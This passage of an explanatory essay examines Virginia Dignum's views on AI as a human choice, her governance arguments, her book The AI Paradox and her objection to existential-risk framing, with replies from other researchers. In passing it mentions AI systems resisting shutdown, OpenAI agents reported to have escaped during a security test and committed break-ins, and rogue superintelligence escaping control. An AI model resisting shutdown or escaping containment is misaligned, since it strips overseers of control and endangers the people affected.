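Her ACM title sometimes appeared when she was not speaking for ACM. Tech Policy Press lists her as the council's co-chair in her contributor biography, and TU Wien lists her as chair in connection with a visiting fellowship in Vienna.

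She wrote the book and gave her longest interview as a professor. Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, published the interview on 21 July 2026 and introduced her by her university post and her book, without mentioning ACM. The last year for which ACM lists her as co-chair had probably ended by then, so this interview and her essays from that summer and autumn may fall outside her term.

### AI as a human choice

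Dignum's starting point is that people make AI and therefore remain responsible for it. In the Carnegie interview she said that many people, including policymakers, treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. She called this completely wrong, because people build AI and so have options, "starting with the option of not building it". In most cases a very small group makes these decisions, and she thinks that treating AI as inevitable leaves everyone else feeling powerless to change them.

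Developers also make many smaller choices. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), Dignum listed what data they collect, whose interests they put first, what they optimise and which trade-offs they accept. If a bank trains a model to approve loans with as few defaults as possible, it has chosen to ignore how a refusal harms the applicant. By Dignum's reasoning, the bank cannot later blame the algorithm for the refusals.

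The weak point in this argument is that a company that stops building a system cannot make its rivals stop, so its managers may feel they have no choice even if the industry as a whole has one. Dignum partly meets this objection. She wants international organisations to deal with the most urgent questions about who benefits from technology, and she complains that the race between companies is leaving them behind.

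More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories also called for collective action on 28 July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dignum responded three days later with an essay called "Pacing is not direction". In its title, she distinguishes the speed of AI development from its purpose, much as she had in the Carnegie interview ten days earlier, when she asked why people want speed at all and what they get from it.

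### Governance as an innovation challenge

In 2025 Dignum argued that governing AI is itself an innovation challenge. Regulation can lead engineers to invent things, although companies often object that it slows engineers down. For example, if a law requires an AI system to explain its decisions, engineers have to design a system that can do so.

Her comments on different kinds of AI support this view. Most current systems learn statistical patterns from data. Dignum told Carnegie Council that developers can also build AI from rules, plans or causal relations. She said these less fashionable systems are more transparent and easier to regulate, though they have their own problems. A strict transparency rule might therefore lead to more research funding for them.

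Two speakers in Delhi made proposals that would need new methods. Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption Labs, wanted model providers to report which languages they cover and what they have not tested. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had also served on the UN advisory body, called for a science of measuring AI's effects on society, which she named "AI metrology", and said ACM would launch a journal for it. The SEA-LION team's difficulties with Lao and Khmer suggest that neither proposal is simple to carry out.

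The argument is weaker for rules that mainly add costs engineers can't remove, such as the general duty to get copyright permission that ACM's US committee warned against in 2023.

Ioannidis, ACM's president, also had a different idea of what to govern. He told the session that the technology itself raises no social issue and that innovation in it should be unrestricted. He would instead regulate the data that people feed into a system and how they use the result. Dignum agrees that use matters. She had opened the session by saying that AI systems cause harm because they are part of institutional, economic and political systems. But she also told Umeå University that developers make social choices when they decide what a model should optimise. If so, Ioannidis's approach would leave some of those choices unregulated, including the bank's decision to count only defaults.

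### Present harms and concentrated power

Dignum thinks the debate should focus on who holds power over AI and whom it already harms. She also told Carnegie Council that money invested in AI, including public funds and pension savings, cannot be used for anything else, and called the investment "a huge gamble and definitely a pyramid scheme".

"Pyramid scheme" overstates her case. The organisers of such a scheme pay earlier investors with money from later ones, whereas she was describing companies that may never earn enough to repay anyone. That is closer to a speculative bubble. She had raised that comparison in March 2026 in an essay titled "Is AI the new Tulip Mania?", which refers to the Dutch trade in tulip bulbs that collapsed in 1637.

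Her criticism of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, shows more clearly which harms concern her. She welcomed the Church's effort to address the moral consequences of AI, but thought that the text accepted too readily that AI was inevitable, and that it presented AI as the central problem of the age when people in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria face more urgent ones. She was troubled that Anthropic had taken part while civil society groups, people harmed by AI and the workers who prepare its training data had very little say.

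Jibu Elias, a researcher and activist on the Delhi panel, gave more specific examples. He said a data centre in the Indian state of Telangana drew groundwater in a district already short of it. The company told him it had consulted community leaders, but the local leader he contacted knew nothing about this. Elias also said that Google's Gemini does not cover the languages of large tribal populations in India. This is one person's account, and he did not name the data centre company, but it describes harm that people can already investigate.

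*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 essay on a blog that carried Dignum's writing, is probably by her. It adds a warning about a danger to democracy: people can now fabricate reactions to a news story as well as the story itself, which creates the appearance of a public debate that never took place.

### The AI Paradox

Princeton University Press published Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* on 17 February 2026. Her central claim is that the more AI can do, the more it shows that human intelligence is irreplaceable. Each of the eight chapters takes up a paradox, and the later ones cover regulation, power and superintelligence, according to the contents list (Dignum, 2026).

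Dignum bases this claim on a distinction between tasks and people. She told Umeå University that machines can analyse images faster than radiologists in certain contexts, but that humans combine such skills with ethical judgement, social understanding and responsibility. Kirkus Reviews calls her book *The AI Paradox* "a reassuring counterpoint" to the fear that AI will overwhelm society.

The distinction is useful in a hospital, where somebody has to talk to the patient and answer for a mistake, but it is less useful for predicting what machines will be unable to do. Dignum pointed out to Carnegie Council that people tend to stop calling a system AI once it works, as they did with spam filters. Similarly, a defender of the paradox could call every new machine ability a mere task, so that no achievement would count against the claim. Radiologists can also take only limited comfort from the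 distinction, since a hospital that automates most of their tasks may need fewer of them.

She is more provocative about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking. In the interview she called it an "artificial god" that its promoters offer as the answer to every problem. She then argued that if AGI means something more intelligent than any one person, it already exists, because people working together are more intelligent than each of them alone. She would therefore use AI to help people cooperate rather than try to build a machine that replaces them.

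This is an appealing research goal, but it doesn't answer the people who worry about AGI. They usually fear a system that could outperform whole organisations, which Dignum's definition leaves out. A committee may be cleverer than each of its members and still be outperformed by a machine that works faster and can copy itself.

### Her objection to existential-risk framing

Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Dignum mainly objects to the idea that AI is itself the danger, because people decide how to build it, where to use it and who oversees it. She does not claim that AI is safe.

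She made part of this case in *AI Consciousness is a Red Herring in the Safety Debate* (Dignum, 2026), a letter to *The Guardian* of 6 January 2026. She wrote that people should take AI risks seriously but need clearer concepts. She regards a system's resistance to being shut down as a matter of design, not as evidence that the system is conscious. This is a sound point about consciousness, but it does not address most of the worry about extinction, because a system that blocks its own shutdown could be just as dangerous if it feels nothing.

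On 12 February she discussed the effects of dramatic language. She had reacted sharply to an interview with the historian Yuval Harari at Davos, and in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (2026) she restated her position more carefully. She complained that prominent thinkers who discuss AI in "civilizational or quasi-mythical terms" influence what the public understands, what policymakers prioritize and where investors put their money, though she did not want to silence anyone.

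Eight days later, in Delhi, she said that people too often frame safety in technical terms, such as model alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and containing the most advanced systems. She added that these tools matter and that developing them further is crucial. Hooker was harsher about the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley in England in 2023. She remembered it as all about existential risk, with no accountability for the timelines people gave.

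Dignum made her most direct statement in an essay on 12 September 2026, after journalists from at least five countries had asked her about AI "taking control". Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dignum titled her essay "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might." Read literally, the title means that a catastrophe is possible but that companies would be to blame.

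### Replies from researchers who take the risk seriously

The strongest reply to Dignum accepts much of what she says. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is that it would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He considers whether a "rogue" system escapes control secondary. He thinks many people find the rogue scenario implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk along with it.

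If a small group used such a system to design a lethal virus, people would make choices at every stage, and the result could still be extinction. Dignum would be right that people are responsible, but that would not reduce the risk. Her demand for accountable companies would help if a few firms kept control of the technology, but much less if the knowledge spread to people whom no regulator could find.

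People can also be responsible for something they do not control, as with the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. People chose to build the agents and run the security test, but there is no indication that anyone chose the break-ins. Dignum is right that somebody should answer for the break-ins, but having made a system does not mean that people can stop it.

Her claim that dramatic talk affects priorities is better supported, though the evidence is mixed. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), a philosophical paper, identifies the "Distraction Argument" as one of three common objections to existential-risk concerns and notes that such scepticism has received little rigorous academic treatment. The argument alone cannot show that the risk is low, and if the chance of extinction were above 10%, attention to it would hardly be a distraction.

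Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

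This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. But it covers only the first of the three effects Dignum described in February, the effect on public understanding. The experiments did not test how legislators divide their time or how investors and research funders divide their money, where choosing one purpose more often leaves less for another. Reactions to a few headlines also cannot show what years of such coverage might do.

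### Comparison with the council's texts

Dignum and the council agree most clearly on responsibility. The accountability principle in the 2023 text is close to her starting point. That text calls for weighing benefits and harms in high-risk uses, and Dignum similarly asks, for every use of AI, whether it is appropriate for the problem at all. Matthews went further on accountability in Delhi, asking whether anyone was serious about AI safety if nobody went to jail for doing bad things with AI.

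Dignum and the buy-or-build paper differ more on corporate power. The paper advises governments to work around the dominance of a few companies, while Dignum regards that dominance as a political problem that society should change. Both present alternatives to the large companies as valuable, though. Dignum told Carnegie Council that academic and non-profit groups make significant contributions to generative AI, and people who built public models helped write the paper.

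The council's texts are also more favourable to speed than Dignum is. The brief on AI-assisted programming treats faster development as a major benefit. Dignum asks why people want to be faster and suggests that some development should be slow and purposeful, which no council text from her term does.

The council appears to have taken no position on existential risk. The 2023 principles, which predate her term, mention "catastrophic harm", which could mean anything from a failed power grid to extinction. The TechBrief on agentic AI covers a narrower loss of control, in systems that companies already use. Hubinger and Dignum could both support closing the gaps it identifies, however likely they think extinction is.
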